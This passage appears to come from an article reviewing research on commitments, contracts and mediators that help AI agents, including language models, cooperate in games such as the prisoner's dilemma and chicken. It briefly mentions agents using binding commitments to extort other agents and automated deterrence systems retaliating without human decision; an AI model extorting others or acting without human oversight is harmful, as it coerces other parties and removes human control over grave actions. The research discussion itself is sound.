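*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes two-stage games in which agents first make commitments and then act. A simple commitment can help everyone if it rules out a threat that was stopping the others from cooperating. Conditional commitments can achieve more, but they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Two agents may also implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Competing companies would have a reason to keep their agents' code secret.

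Hammond and colleagues ask which commitments people should allow AI agents to make. An agent could use a binding commitment to extort another agent, or to protect itself by making clear that it never gives in to threats. A ban on all commitments would prevent both uses, along with the ordinary promises that agents need to rely on each other. One of their case studies is automated deterrence, in which a machine would retaliate without waiting for a human decision. Such a system could cause a disaster if it responded to a false alarm.

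### Contracts and mediators

An outside party can make commitments safer by accepting only compatible ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements of this kind in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, played by six language models in every possible combination. Without any help, all six models played selfishly throughout.

Under a contract, players agree in advance to pay each other depending on what they do. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

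A mediator publishes a plan, and each player can either let it act for them or act alone. The plan might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone, which protects that player from exploitation.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Relying on repeated encounters worked much less well when partners kept changing, even though agents could look up a new partner's past behavior. Cooperation increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly about their own payoffs, so the arrangements did not depend on goodwill.

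Cobben and colleagues also found that mediation was the most effective of five interventions in their written scenarios, which included chicken and battle of the sexes. The largest improvements reached 31%. Their version of chicken counts mutual yielding as success, so part of any gain there could come from agents becoming more cautious rather than agreeing on who yields.

Both arrangements would need changes to settle who yields. Tewolde and colleagues prove that their mechanisms can support any outcome that is better for every player than an existing equilibrium. In a game where one agent must yield, neither "A yields" nor "B yields" is better for both agents, so the proof doesn't help choose between them.

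A contract could still remove most of the conflict. If yielding costs 1 and the agent that holds firm pays the other 0.5, each loses 0.5 whichever role it gets. Neither then has a reason to race for either role, but they still need a way to decide who yields. If both delegate to a mediator, it can toss a coin for them, like the shared coin in a correlated equilibrium. If one agent refuses to delegate and holds firm, the mediator faces the same choice as the program that doesn't recognize its opponent. Always yielding on behalf of the agent that delegated would reward the refusal, and always holding firm would cause a crash.
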